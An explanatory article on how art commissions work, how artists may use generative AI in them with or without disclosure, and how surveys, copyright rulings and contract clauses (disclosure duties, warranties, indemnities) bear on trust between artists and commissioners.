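# Checking whether commissioned art was made with generative AI, and why trust in commissions is eroding

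## How a commission works and where generative AI can enter it

An art commission is a picture that an artist makes to order from a client's description. The client, or commissioner, can be a private person who wants a portrait of a game character or a company that needs a book cover. Much of this trade now happens online between people who never meet, and the artist usually delivers a digital file. Since about 2022, almost anyone has been able to get a finished-looking picture within a minute or so from an image generator, an AI model that produces pictures from text, other pictures or both. Some artists use these models in commissioned work without telling the client, and commissioners who want work made by a person have begun to ask for proof. The proof they can get depends largely on how the commission is carried out, because some ways of working leave almost no record of how the picture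 was made.

### From brief to final file

Suppose a commissioner wants a full-length portrait of her tabletop game character, a ranger in a green cloak, standing in a forest. She looks through portfolios, finds an artist whose style suits her, and sends a brief, a short description of the job, usually with reference pictures.

Writing the brief is difficult. In *MAIA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide it into five visual items (subject, composition, lighting, colour palette and style) and three practical ones (what the picture is for, its dimensions and format, and which files the artist will hand over). People without art training leave many of these out. One participant in the study wanted a laid-off truck driver shown as "a ghost in his own machine" but named no medium, scale or palette. MAIA is a set of AI agents that question the commissioner and then draft the brief, so generative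 AI can enter a commission before any artist has seen it. The designers limited the system to text because they feared that generated pictures would replace the commissioner's half-formed idea.

The artist answers with a quote. For example, senri's price list, *COMMISSION MENU*, charges $120 for a full-body character and $50 more for a detailed background, so the ranger in her forest would cost $170, with at least half due up front. The Sydney illustrator Reyes, in *You want to commission an artist, but don't know where to start?*, says deposits in Australia are usually 20–50%. Reyes also recommends a written agreement on the subject, format, price, deadline and number of changes, and says an email is often enough for a private job.

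Senri then sends a few thumbnails (small, quick compositions), works up the one the commissioner picks into a rough painting with outlines, and asks for the rest of the money once she approves it. Senri finishes the piece only after that. Other artists collect the balance at delivery. Changes cost more the later they come. According to Reyes, most artists include one or two rounds of small corrections in the price and charge extra for a request that was never in the brief, such as a second dog. At the end, the commissioner downloads the final file from a link.

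The client asks for the thumbnails and the rough painting so she can steer the result. They are also process evidence, meaning records of how the artist made the picture, and in many commissions they are the only such records the client sees.

Commercial commissions follow much the same course, with more paperwork. Most of the illustrator Cicak's jobs begin when an art director or creative director gets in touch, according to *Commercial Illustration 101*. The two discuss timing, rights and payment, the client sends a contract, and the first drawings are black-and-white sketches. The larger difference is in the rights. A private commissioner normally gets permission to hang the picture at home or use it as a profile image, while the artist keeps the copyright (Australian law makes an exception for some commissioned portraits). A business pays an additional fee for a commercial licence, but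 *Usage Rights of Commission Work*, guidance from the commission platform CREPE, warns both parties that this fee does not transfer the copyright.

### Direct dealing and platforms

Many artists take commissions directly, through public posts and private messages on X, Bluesky, Weibo or Xiaohongshu. There is no intermediary, and the message history is often the whole contract. Commission platforms add order forms, payment handling and rules, but they differ in how much contact they allow between artist and client and in who holds the money.

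VGen, whose clients include streamers and fans, offers two ways to commission art. In a custom proposal, the artist reads the request and replies with a scope, a timeline and a price, which the client may pay in stages. An instant order has a fixed price, and the client pays before any discussion. According to VGen's *Buyer Protection Features*, the platform's payment system holds the client's money until the artist completes the commission or the stage being paid for. PayPal payments reach the artist immediately, which gives the client less leverage if she later doubts the work.

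At the other extreme, clients and artists on the Japanese platform Skeb do not communicate with each other about a request, as Otaku Study's *Skeb Introduces 'Conditional Resend Request' Functionality For Commissions* (2021) complained. The name has since come to describe a way of working. On VGen, for example, the artist zettanoia sells "skeb-style" painted busts from $40, with no work-in-progress images and no major revisions. This suits artists who want creative freedom, but the commissioner receives a finished picture without evidence of how it was made, unless the artist volunteers some.

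Fiverr, a general freelance marketplace that offers illustration among hundreds of services, permits AI in every category. It expects clients who don't want AI used to say so before ordering or immediately afterwards. Mihuashi, a large Chinese commission platform, certifies artists after a review and has marked some pictures as AI-generated.

### What an image generator does

Many image generators are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and train a neural network to remove it, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The program can also start from an existing drawing with some noise added, so that the result keeps the drawing's layout but has new surface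 detail. Or the user can limit the process to one marked area, a technique called inpainting, which editing programs offer as generative fill. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, using patterns from its training data. For example, the US Copyright Office examined a prompt for a picture of a cat smoking a pipe. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* points out that the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size or pose, so the model supplied them.

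### Degrees of AI use

An artist can use a generative AI model in a commission in several ways, which differ in how much of the delivered picture the model generates.

| Degree of AI use | What the generator supplies | What the artist does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and references | Pictures to look at; none goes into the file | Draws and paints everything |
| Tracing or painting over | The design, sometimes also the pixels underneath | Redraws or repaints the surface |
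| Rendering the artist's sketch | Colour, light, texture and finish | Designs and sketches the picture, corrects the result |
| Generative fill | One area, such as a background | Makes the rest |
| Full generation | The whole picture | Writes prompts, selects, perhaps retouches |

The table's order is rough. Filling a small gap in a meadow involves far less AI than rendering a whole sketch, even though it appears lower in the table.

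People disagree most about the top row. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) surveyed freelancers and clients from many trades about which uses of AI are minor or major. Clients classed idea generation as major, while many freelancers thought it minor as long as the model only helped with early brainstorming. An artist who looks at twenty generated cloaks and then designs her own may honestly believe she has nothing to declare. Clients also bring in generated references. VGen otherwise bans generative AI, but it does not penalise clients who do this by mistake, and it lets the artist decide whether to take the job.

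Painting over a generated picture is the usual form of outright deception. VGen reports that a growing number of artists do this to pass the result off as fully human-made. The platform's general rules would forbid most of this even if no AI were involved, because they bar artists from tracing any existing image in a commission, except templates that their makers publish for tracing.

Using AI to render a sketch is harder to judge, because the artist has contributed part of the work. The artist Kris Kashtanova made *Rose Enigma* by feeding a hand-drawn illustration and text prompts into a generator. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Copyright Office accepted that copyright protects the human-made elements that remain perceptible in such an output. This protection covers the drawing but not the finish added by the generator.

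Generative fill can affect an even smaller area of a picture, or a very large area. The research prototype in *AI-Instruments* (2025) lets a user brush over part of a picture of a castle and change the colour and drawing style only there. It can also build an entire landscape around a single bird.

Suppose the artist painting the ranger asked a generator for cloak ideas, designed and painted the figure by hand, and used generative fill for the forest behind her. The picture would break the rules on Skeb, which banned illustrations made even partly with AI in December 2022 (Morrissy, 2022, *Japanese Art Commission Platform Skeb Bans AI Art*). The commission site Banchan forbids artists only from "significantly relying" on generative AI. Its policy allows a generated rough sketch as a starting point and exempts helper tools such as Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill (Marchán, *What's your policy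 on AI usage?*). It is unclear whether generating a whole forest would count as significant reliance. On Fiverr the picture would be acceptable unless the commissioner had asked for no AI. If the picture is treated like the Copyright Office's example of a film with AI-made background art, quoted in TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*, American copyright law would protect the figure but not the forest.

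Like the platforms, commissioners and artists disagree about what counts as AI use. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community that trades in anime-style character art and strongly discourages AI. Even there, members disputed whether brainstorming with a model, tracing, pose references or automated brushes counted, though they often treated AI use as a yes-or-no matter when accusing someone. It is more useful to ask which parts of the picture came from a generator and whether the agreement allowed it. Undisclosed AI use here means use that the artist did not declare and that the agreement either forbade or required the artist to declare.

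### What the commissioner is paying for

Commissioners pay partly for labour. Reyes lists the hours of sketching and finishing first among the factors that set the price, followed by the years an artist has spent building skill, and then materials. Commissioners also pay to see their own ideas take shape. The people Shen and colleagues interviewed often ordered pictures of characters they had invented, and they valued the artist's care and the conversation along the way. They knew about image generators but still chose human artists. They objected to hidden AI use mainly because it misrepresented the time and effort behind the picture. They also worried that artists might feed their character designs into a model without permission.

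This group is small, young and from one community, and other buyers feel differently. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 145 clients across the freelance economy, and about 81% encouraged some use of AI. A client who mainly wants a usable banner by Friday may not care how the artist makes it.

Companies also ask because AI use can affect copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that purely AI-generated material gets no copyright and that prompts alone, with the technology then generally available, do not give a person enough control to count as the author of the output. A publisher who unknowingly buys a fully generated cover may therefore have paid for an exclusive licence to something that any competitor can copy. Generative fill on a corner of the sky would hardly matter to that publisher, but it might well bother the ranger's owner,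 who paid $50 for a background and assumed that somebody would paint it. Experiments that Shen and colleagues cite found that viewers rate art lower when it carries an AI label, so what people believe about a piece matters as well as how it was made.

### Why the finished file settles so little

The final file of a digital commission is typically a PNG or JPEG, which is a grid of coloured pixels. When the artist exports it, the software merges everything into that grid and discards the underlying sketch, the order of the strokes and any abandoned versions. A pixel's stored value doesn't show whether it came from a brush or a generator. According to *how the process works*, the illustrator O'Carrigan may have dozens of working files for a single ink drawing with digital colour, while the client receives only the finished artwork.

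When Skeb banned AI, its staff recommended that artists submit a PSD, a Photoshop file that can keep the sketch, lines, colours and effects on separate layers. They cautioned that without one it is difficult to tell whether an illustration contains AI-generated parts. Skeb did not require the file, so many commissioners still have only the flat picture to examine.

Anyone who judges from the flat picture can raise a false alarm, by judging a human-made picture to be AI-made, or make a miss, by accepting an AI-made picture as human work. A false alarm harms the artist, who may lose her livelihood, while a miss harms the commissioner, who has paid for labour that nobody did. VGen regards the false alarm as much the worse error and says that it takes action against an artist only when it is completely certain. In the ranger example, nobody can say whether a verdict of "AI" would be a false alarm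 or a correct finding until the artist and commissioner have agreed whether a generated forest makes the picture AI-made.

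## Why commissioners and artists have come to distrust each other

A commissioner who receives only a flat picture has to take the artist's word for how it was made. Buyers now have some reason to doubt it, because a number of sellers have passed off generated pictures as human work. Artists have grievances too. Many have lost jobs to image generators, and some of their remaining clients send them generated pictures to copy, or put a finished drawing through a model without asking.

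### Sellers who admitted using AI

Karen Bachini, a Brazilian influencer, admitted using AI tools on illustrations she had sold as original artwork through a subscription service. Customers and artists had noticed traits of generated images in them, and after public criticism she apologised for misleading buyers about who had made the art. This account comes from the OECD's *Influencer Sells AI-Generated Art as Original, Faces Backlash and Admits Deception*, an AI-written summary in an intergovernmental database of AI incidents. According to the summary, Bachini used AI "to create or finalize" the pieces, so it is unclear how much of them she drew. Subscribers might feel differently about generated shading on her own drawing than about a picture made entirely from a prompt, but they couldn't judge for themselves because she hadn't told them she used AI.

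Several games companies have made similar apologies to players. In June 2026 Panache Digital Games, the studio of *Assassin's Creed* co-creator Patrice Désilets, showed *1666: Amsterdam* at the Summer Game Fest and released a demo. *Mroczny Assassin's Creed pod ostrzałem. Twórcy przyznają się do użycia AI* (Petryszyn, 2026) reports that players soon suspected parts of the game were AI-generated, and that the studio admitted it. The studio called this an "oversight" and promised that the full game would contain no AI-generated assets, according to *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* (Gerblick, 2026). It later cut the generated material from the demo. GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo* includes the project lead's earlier explanation that the team had grown so used to seeing these assets that it no longer noticed they were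 AI. If so, the studio may have misled players unintentionally, by losing track of which files came from where. A freelancer with a folder full of reference pictures could make the same mistake.

The makers of the online game *RuneScape* had promised not to use generative AI, but later had to withdraw a trailer containing it and apologise to players. They blamed an outside "partner", according to GamesRadar+'s *RuneScape devs take down trailer, apologize to players*. Of these cases, this one most resembles a commission gone wrong. If the partner was at fault, the company was in much the same position as a private commissioner who asks for human work, receives something else and fails to notice.

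UK Games Expo also broke its own new ban on AI, and apologised in October 2026 for a social media post that contained AI-assisted artwork, according to *UK Games Expo apologises after social media post* (Girdwood, 2026). *Creative Assembly Takes Responsibility for Total War* (Nelva, 2026) reports that the studio Creative Assembly took responsibility the same month for a controversy over *Total War: Shogun 2 – Complete Edition* and repudiated AI art. Unknown Worlds pulled an advertisement for *Subnautica 2* after a backlash over AI and promised "strict measures" to prevent a repeat, according to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 Tar Trek ad sparks backlash over AI*. Companies like these can pay people to check artwork before publishing it, but someone buying a single portrait has to check it herself.

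These cases are known because somebody complained or the people responsible confessed. Successful deceptions go unreported, so a list of scandals can't show how common undisclosed AI use is.

Envato, a company that sells stock design materials and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 people in 103 countries and territories. The results give a rough idea of how often creative workers use AI without telling clients. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026), a sponsored article about the survey, reports that 87% of respondents use AI at work at least occasionally. More than half of those users had used it on key client work without telling the client, which would be more than two-fifths of all respondents.

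The survey gives commissioners good reason not to treat an artist's silence as an assurance that no AI was used, but it doesn't show how likely their own illustrator is to be cheating. "Creatives" is a much wider category than illustrators, and a company that sells AI tools probably reaches a lot of people who like them. Nor does silence always count as undisclosed AI use in the sense used here, because many of these clients may never have forbidden AI or asked about it.

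### Work lost to image generators

Artists have a more direct reason to distrust clients, who have replaced some of them with generative AI. In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published a survey of 549 illustrators. Of these, 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 新京报 that drew on a report in the trade magazine The Bookseller. Corrêa de Brito's *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026), on a Brazilian comics site, gives the same main figures.

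The Association of Photographers, which represents professionals mostly in Britain and Europe, repeated its own survey in January 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that about 600 people responded, a fifth of the membership. The two surveys compare as follows.

| | Illustrators | Photographers |
|---|---|---|
| Who could answer | Anyone in the trade who saw an open call | Members of the association |
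| Replies | 549 | About 600 |
| Had lost work to generative AI, 2026 | 46% | 58% |
| Had lost work to generative AI, 2025 | 32% | 58% |
| Reported size of losses | At least £2,500 in a year for over half of those able to estimate | £34,900 on average |

Neither group is a random sample. The illustrators' survey was open to anyone who came across it. Its introduction, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, said that the results would support campaigning and direct conversations with government, and that some illustrators were already seeing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of their style. The association also invited people whom AI had not affected, but illustrators who had recently lost work to AI had more reason to respond than those who were fully booked. Most questions were optional, so some percentages may rest on fewer than 549 answers.

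The jump from 32% to 46% could partly reflect a different set of volunteers, but an earlier survey also suggests a rise. In 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union that includes illustrators, found that a quarter of the illustrators who replied had lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The photographers' figure was already high in 2025 and didn't change in 2026.

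Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest. The overall figure was 46%, which implies that roughly two in five respondents placed themselves in such a group.

Of the illustrators who knew they had lost work and could estimate its value, over half had lost at least £2,500 in twelve months, about the price of twenty ranger portraits in the earlier example. Almost a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. According to 新京报, the association's report warns against blaming AI for everything, because a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets have also hurt illustrators.

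The photographers' average loss deserves less confidence. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that it more than doubled in a year. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives the average as £34,900 and the total as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the pound and dollar amounts conflict. If the dollar amount is correct, the total was about £1.012 million, or 29 times the average. The average may therefore describe only about 29 photographers who put a number on their losses. If so, one or two large claims could have raised it substantially. Respondents as a whole also reported a 10% rise in income, although they licensed 65% fewer commissioned images.

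Despite these weaknesses, both surveys show that several hundred working professionals believe clients have already replaced them with generative AI. An artist who believes this has happened to her may well question the next client's reasons for asking to see her sketches.

### Generated briefs and human copies

Clients who still hire illustrators often send them AI-generated pictures. In the Association of Illustrators survey, 62% of respondents had received such images in a brief or a moodboard (a collection of pictures that shows the look a client wants). Generating images can be a real help to clients without art training. A client who can't describe a ranger's cloak, for example, can generate several and point to the one they want.

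The difficulty comes when the client wants that exact generated image. According to 新京报, clients had asked 36% of the illustrators to copy, alter or redraw one. Corrêa de Brito describes the same 36% as having been hired to make a copy. The first wording is broader, since some may have been asked only for changes and others may have refused the job. Some comics artists have lost work to AI, and others have taken jobs redrawing or refining its output.

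Such a job can pay badly. The survey also found that 31% of respondents had been pressured to lower their fees and 27% to deliver faster. It doesn't tie these pressures specifically to generated briefs, but a link is plausible. A client who arrives with a finished-looking picture may think most of the work is done, while the artist still has to correct the anatomy, work out the parts that make no sense and paint the whole thing.

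Private customers now also hire professionals to recreate images, music or designs they generated with AI, according to TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*. Some like what the AI produced but still want a person involved in making it. A company called Art & See offers this as a service, making physical art from generated images that customers send in. The article connects the practice with "human washing", in which brands use the appeal of human craft to market themselves, sometimes while hiding their own use of AI.

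A customer who commissions a handmade copy of a generated picture knows what she is buying, but people who see the copy later may not. A faithful copy keeps the generated picture's composition and lighting, and perhaps its mistakes. Viewers may spot these and accuse the artist of using a generator, although she painted every stroke herself. Her sketches and layered files would clear her of that charge. But a later buyer could wrongly conclude from the same evidence that a person designed the picture, because the files can show that somebody drew it without showing where the idea came from. An artist who takes such work would be wise to keep the client's brief along with her own files.

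### Clients who run an artist's work through a model

The people Shen and colleagues interviewed worried that artists might feed a client's character designs into a model. Artists have the same worry about clients. In 2026 a Malaysian artist complained on Threads that a customer had used an AI program to colour her finished black-and-white drawing. She said she had told the customer not to do this, in a post quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *Local artist calls out customer for allegedly using AI* (2026). She had spent hours on the details and asked why anyone who wanted colour would commission a drawing without it. It also annoyed her that her finished piece had been called a "sketch".

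Many commenters took her side, and one called the customer rude. The story doesn't include the customer's version. Someone who took the drawing for a sketch may have thought colouring it was no worse than framing it. To the artist, it replaced a deliberate choice with machine-generated colour and put her drawing into a system without her consent. Whether the customer also broke an agreement depends on its terms, and many private commissions have no clause prohibiting clients from doing this.

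A client can do the same thing before the picture is finished, by having a generator complete the rough painting that the artist sends for approval. In the ranger commission, a dishonest client could stop replying once she had the rough, finish it with a model and save $85, the second half of the fee. The published surveys don't show how often this happens, but the risk is enough to make an artist hesitate, because the sketches that would reassure an honest client would also help a dishonest one finish the picture without her. A layered file, with the lines already separated from the colours, would help even more.

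Fear of AI training makes some artists more guarded about finished work too. In the Association of Illustrators survey, 98% of respondents wanted AI companies to obtain permission before training on copyrighted illustrations. PetaPixel reports that the number of photos publicly visible on the websites of Association of Photographers members has fallen by 46%. The association says the most likely cause is concern about scraping, the automated copying of pictures from the web. Removing photos may protect them, but it leaves potential clients with less work to look through before hiring someone. If illustrators do the same, new clients will have less old work to compare a delivery with, and may trust the artist less.

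### Artists and clients who don't object to AI

Many people in the trade see nothing wrong with AI. Four in five clients surveyed by Hwang and colleagues encouraged some use of it. TechRadar's customers liked their generated pictures enough to pay for a copy. Adobe, which sells image generators, surveyed creative workers for *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) and found that most were undecided. Mid-career professionals and people who earn money from their own content were among the keenest, while younger creatives were the least excited.

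Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, found that most professional visual artists strongly opposed using generative AI, though some face pressure from clients to use it. Those who use AI don't always approve of it. A separate industry survey, covered by May (2026) in *The state of the creative industry 2026*, describes a profession "using AI tools it doesn't trust".

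The trade bodies also leave room for some uses. The two associations and three other British creators' organisations published a campaign report, *Brave New World?*, which calls for consent, licensing and payment when AI companies use creative work. In Creative Boom's article about the launch, also titled *Brave New World?*, the campaigners say they are not rejecting technology. The article accepts that some AI tools can help with practical tasks and day-to-day work, but objects to generators built on scraped art that now compete with the people who made it. An illustrator who agrees with this position could still use an AI tool to sort her reference pictures.

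An artist who uses AI, even lightly, can lose a commission by saying so. If she mentions that she looked at generated cloaks before designing her own, a client who considers this major AI use may go elsewhere. If she keeps quiet, a client who wouldn't have minded may find out later and wonder what else she left out. A client's request for the layered file can also cause distrust. The client may only want reassurance, but an artist who has already lost work to a generator can't tell whether the file will end up in one.

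## Agreeing the AI terms before work starts

Commissioners and artists can avoid many of these quarrels by agreeing on the use of AI before any payment. Suppose a publisher offers an illustrator £600 to paint a lighthouse in a storm for the cover of a novel. They settle the size, the deadline and the number of corrections by email, but neither mentions image generators. The illustrator paints the lighthouse and uses generative fill for the clouds. She considers this a normal way to save an afternoon, but the publisher feels cheated when it finds out.

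A page of plain terms would have made both sides' obligations clear. Such terms usually start with how the illustrator may use AI and when she has to tell the publisher about it. They then cover what she confirms at delivery, which records she keeps, how long the publisher has to raise a doubt, and what she owes if the doubt is right.

### When nobody mentions AI

When nobody mentions AI, freelancers and clients draw different conclusions. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers about telling clients that they use AI. Sixteen, the largest group, said they would do so only if the client asked. Five volunteered everything at the outset, and three wouldn't say at all. The rest decided case by case, or mentioned AI while stressing that they had stayed in charge of the work. One freelancer took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'". Some also treated low pay and a tight deadline as permission.

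The researchers then surveyed 100 more freelancers and asked clients matching questions. About 26% of the clients expected freelancers to volunteer their AI use, but fewer than 9% of the freelancers said they would. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers thought clients could usually spot AI by looking at the work, while the clients rated their own ability to do so barely above the middle of a five-point scale. A freelancer may therefore wrongly believe that a client has noticed the AI and accepted it. Only 2% to 8% of the people in the study, depending on the stage, worked in or hired for the creative arts, so the percentages may not hold for illustrators.

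Suppliers have different defaults too. According to Damonza's *What now?*, the cover design company uses generated elements in its covers unless the author opts out. Under Jacky Winter's *AI Policy* (2025), the illustration agency's artists deliver human-made work unless the client agrees otherwise in writing. A publisher that doesn't state a preference could get either kind of cover, depending on whom it hires.

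Even large companies have found gaps in their rules. In 2023 an illustrator who had worked with the Dungeons & Dragons franchise for nearly a decade used AI on commissioned art for a forthcoming book. Fortune (2023) reported that the franchise learned of it only after fans questioned a strange-looking giant in the art. It then rewrote its guidelines to make clear that artists must not use AI on commissioned work.

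In England, a publisher whose contract doesn't mention AI may still have a claim for misrepresentation, which is a false statement of fact that persuaded someone to enter a contract. If the illustrator's website says she never uses AI, and the publisher hired her partly for that reason, the generated clouds may support a claim. Saying nothing is normally not misrepresentation, because sellers have no general duty to volunteer facts. But a half-truth can be, such as describing only the sketching when the publisher asks how she works.

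The publisher could also claim breach of contract, but would need a term that the illustrator broke. An email promising a cover "painted by hand" would help a great deal, and the word "illustration" alone very little. Private buyers are somewhat better protected. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about the trader or the service becomes part of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy.

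Whoever brings the claim must prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. For misrepresentation, the publisher must prove that the illustrator made the statement, that it was false and that the publisher relied on it. To avoid paying damages, the illustrator must then prove that she had reasonable grounds to believe it. For breach, the publisher must prove the term and the breach, and also its loss if it wants substantial damages. Loss may be difficult to prove if the cover sold the novel as well as a fully painted one would have. Other countries have different rules, but few people anywhere will hire a lawyer over £600, and writing the terms down first is much cheaper.

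### Why copyright makes companies ask

Competitors can copy a fully generated cover because American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler tested this rule by trying to register a picture as the autonomous work of an AI system. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). But the case settles little about a cover that a person mostly painted, because Thaler's picture had no human author.

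The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more useful for mixed pictures. It concludes that an artist can use AI to assist her creativity, but not replace it, without losing copyright. Whether a person contributed enough to an AI output to count as its author has to be judged case by case. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) sets out all eight of the report's conclusions, including that people have copyright in the creative changes they make to AI outputs and in how they select and arrange those outputs. As with the ranger and her generated forest, copyright would protect the lighthouse but probably not the clouds.

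Two of the decisions that Ladhani describes show why records matter. Jason Allen wrote more than 600 prompts for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and then edited the result in Photoshop. The Office refused to register it because prompts were not enough, and it had too little evidence of the edits to decide whether they deserved protection. The Office also refused *A Single Piece of American Cheese* at first, but registered it after its makers sent a time-lapse video of the picture being built up by inpainting, with an explanation of the human work involved. The lawyer Murphy (2025) describes the video in *Using AI in Creative*. The registration covers only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated parts, not the parts themselves.

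A company that doesn't know AI was used in a commission can also claim too much when it registers the copyright. The US Copyright Office first registered the whole of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, then narrowed the registration when it learned that an AI generator had made the pictures. In Canada, according to Illustration Québec's *Illustration and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), courts have not yet decided who, if anyone, is the author of a fully generated image.

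### Defining permitted and forbidden uses

An illustrator can hardly keep to a blanket "no AI" term. Murphy points out that a ban on any AI software is too broad, because Word, Photoshop and Outlook all contain AI. Read literally, the ban would put an illustrator in breach of contract if she let Photoshop find the edge of a lighthouse on a book cover. The publisher could then use this trivial breach as an excuse to back out of a cover it no longer liked.

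Requiring the client's consent for every use causes similar trouble. Barbezieux and Cisse (2026), in *What should my contract say about AI?*, explain that suppliers often can't isolate or switch off AI features that are built into standard programs and change with each update. They suggest requiring consent only when the use is more than "incidental", meaning that the AI generates all or much of what the client receives without "meaningful human input or transformation". Their advice is for business services generally and fits illustration badly. An artist who paints over a generated picture has transformed it, but painting over is also the usual way of passing off generated art as human work.

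Clients' AI policies are often confusing. Hwang and colleagues gave real client policies to 100 freelancers and asked what each one allowed. The freelancers agreed more about outright bans than about other policies, but some still thought a ban allowed some AI use. They overestimated how much AI was allowed by a wider margin when a policy permitted it only for minor tasks. Part of this pattern comes from the answer scale, since any wrong answer about a ban has to be an overestimate. Clients also caused some of the confusion themselves, because several "no AI" policies went on to permit AI for drafting or administrative work.

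The researchers recommend saying what is acceptable at each stage, with examples of permitted and forbidden uses. Several organisations already separate early work from the final picture, though they draw the line in different places:

- Wizards of the Coast's *Generative AI art FAQ* requires artists who work on *Magic: The Gathering* and Dungeons & Dragons not to use generative tools "to create final" products. The full artist handbooks are not public.
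- Jacky Winter's artists may use AI for reference images, mood boards and variations on early sketches. In Jacky Winter's *Dear Jacky* (2025), the agency says that it also had to consider uses such as extending a background.
- The games publisher Hooded Horse writes its ban into contracts and applies it to the early stages of development as well, according to PC Gamer.
- Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* stop a publisher from using AI-generated cover art without the author's approval. A human designer may still use AI as a tool if she controls the final artwork and it "substantially comprises human creation".
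- The publisher Bloomsbury accepts AI for brainstorming and image enhancement but not for generating imagery, even if the artist edits it afterwards, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *AI guidelines for creators*.

The lighthouse cover would fare quite differently under these rules.

| Whose rule | AI for early ideas | Painted lighthouse with generated clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Wizards of the Coast | Public wording doesn't forbid it | Forbidden |
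| Jacky Winter | Allowed | Unclear without written agreement |
| Hooded Horse | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Authors Guild | Allowed as a tool | Probably allowed |
| Bloomsbury | Allowed | Forbidden |

Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) criticises Hooded Horse for banning every use of generative AI instead of only the bad ones. But keeping all generated material out of a studio's folders prevents the mistake made by the team behind *1666: Amsterdam*, which said it had stopped noticing which of its assets were generated. This risk is smaller for a single cover by one illustrator, and Bloomsbury's rule is easier to follow. It lets her look at generated storms for ideas but rules out painting over generated pictures.

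### Telling the client

A duty to disclose covers the uses that the definition leaves open. Murphy quotes an influencer's contract that requires the influencer to get the client's written approval for each use of AI and to keep records of every prompt, output and later change. Such records could help convince the Copyright Office that a person did enough of the work. But keeping them takes a lot of time, and Murphy warns that the client may end up paying for it. A client commissioning a £600 cover with no generated imagery would have little reason to ask for them.

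Some contracts instead limit the share of AI-generated material. The Authors Guild's model clause requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text in a manuscript and suggests a limit of 5%. A percentage limit works badly for pictures because a character's face can take up less than 5% of a cover and still be the part the client cares about most.

Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder" with stricter requirements the more the AI does. Minor uses need no mention, supportive ones need a short note, and substantial ones need a summary of how the work was done. Fully automated work needs approval beforehand or an audit. On the lighthouse cover, the illustrator wouldn't have to mention colour correction, and she could disclose generated reference pictures in one line of an email. If the publisher were willing to consider generated clouds at all, she would have to ask before making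 them.

The agreement should also make it safe to admit a mistake. When a policy banned AI, clients in the study expected to hear about any violation, but freelancers often thought it wiser to stay quiet, because speaking up would confirm their misconduct. An illustrator who realises before delivery that she has left a generated cloud in the picture is more likely to say so if the agreement lets her repaint it without further penalty.

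### Promises, warranties and indemnities

A publisher commissioning a cover can use several kinds of clause to hold the illustrator responsible for AI use. In a promise about conduct, she says what she will or won't do, for example that she won't use an image generator. In a warranty, she states a fact about the cover, for example that it contains no generated imagery. In an indemnity, she agrees to pay a particular cost, such as the publisher's bill if somebody sues it for copyright infringement over the cover. Depending on the wording, she may have to pay even if she did nothing wrong.

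An artist can keep a promise not to use AI and still give a false warranty, because stock material in the work may be AI-generated. The Well-Appointed Desk's *When Best Intentions are Not Enough* describes how a designer laid out her own zine in 2025 using stock illustrations she had found with the "no AI" search filters on Shutterstock and Creative Market. After several readers asked whether the zine contained AI, she went back and checked every purchase. By August 2026, one set of drawings from Creative Market carried an "AI" tag, and the seller's page described using AI. She was sure neither had been there when she bought the set, but she hadn't taken a screenshot. She withdrew the zine, was left with a pile of printed copies and planned to draw replacement illustrations herself.

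She had not used an image generator, so she would have kept a promise not to use one. But a warranty that the zine contained no generated imagery would probably have been false from the start, although the tag doesn't show exactly when or how the seller used AI. A fairer warranty for bought material would say that she had checked the seller's statement and kept a dated copy. She can't know much more than that, because stock sites themselves often rely on what sellers tell them. Adobe Stock, for instance, asks contributors to mark their own generated illustrations when they submit them.

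Subcontractors can also bring AI-generated work into a commission. Hooded Horse published *Workers & Resources: Soviet Republic* with AI-generated icons from an outside supplier whose contract banned them, according to Spilled.gg's *Indie publisher Hooded Horse bans generative AI assets*. Wizards of the Coast banned AI for the artists who made its products, but the ban didn't cover outside vendors. The company had to rethink its arrangements with them when their marketing images appeared to contain AI, as its *An Update on Generative AI Tools and Magic* explains. An illustrator who hires someone to paint a background should therefore have that person agree in writing to the commission's AI terms.

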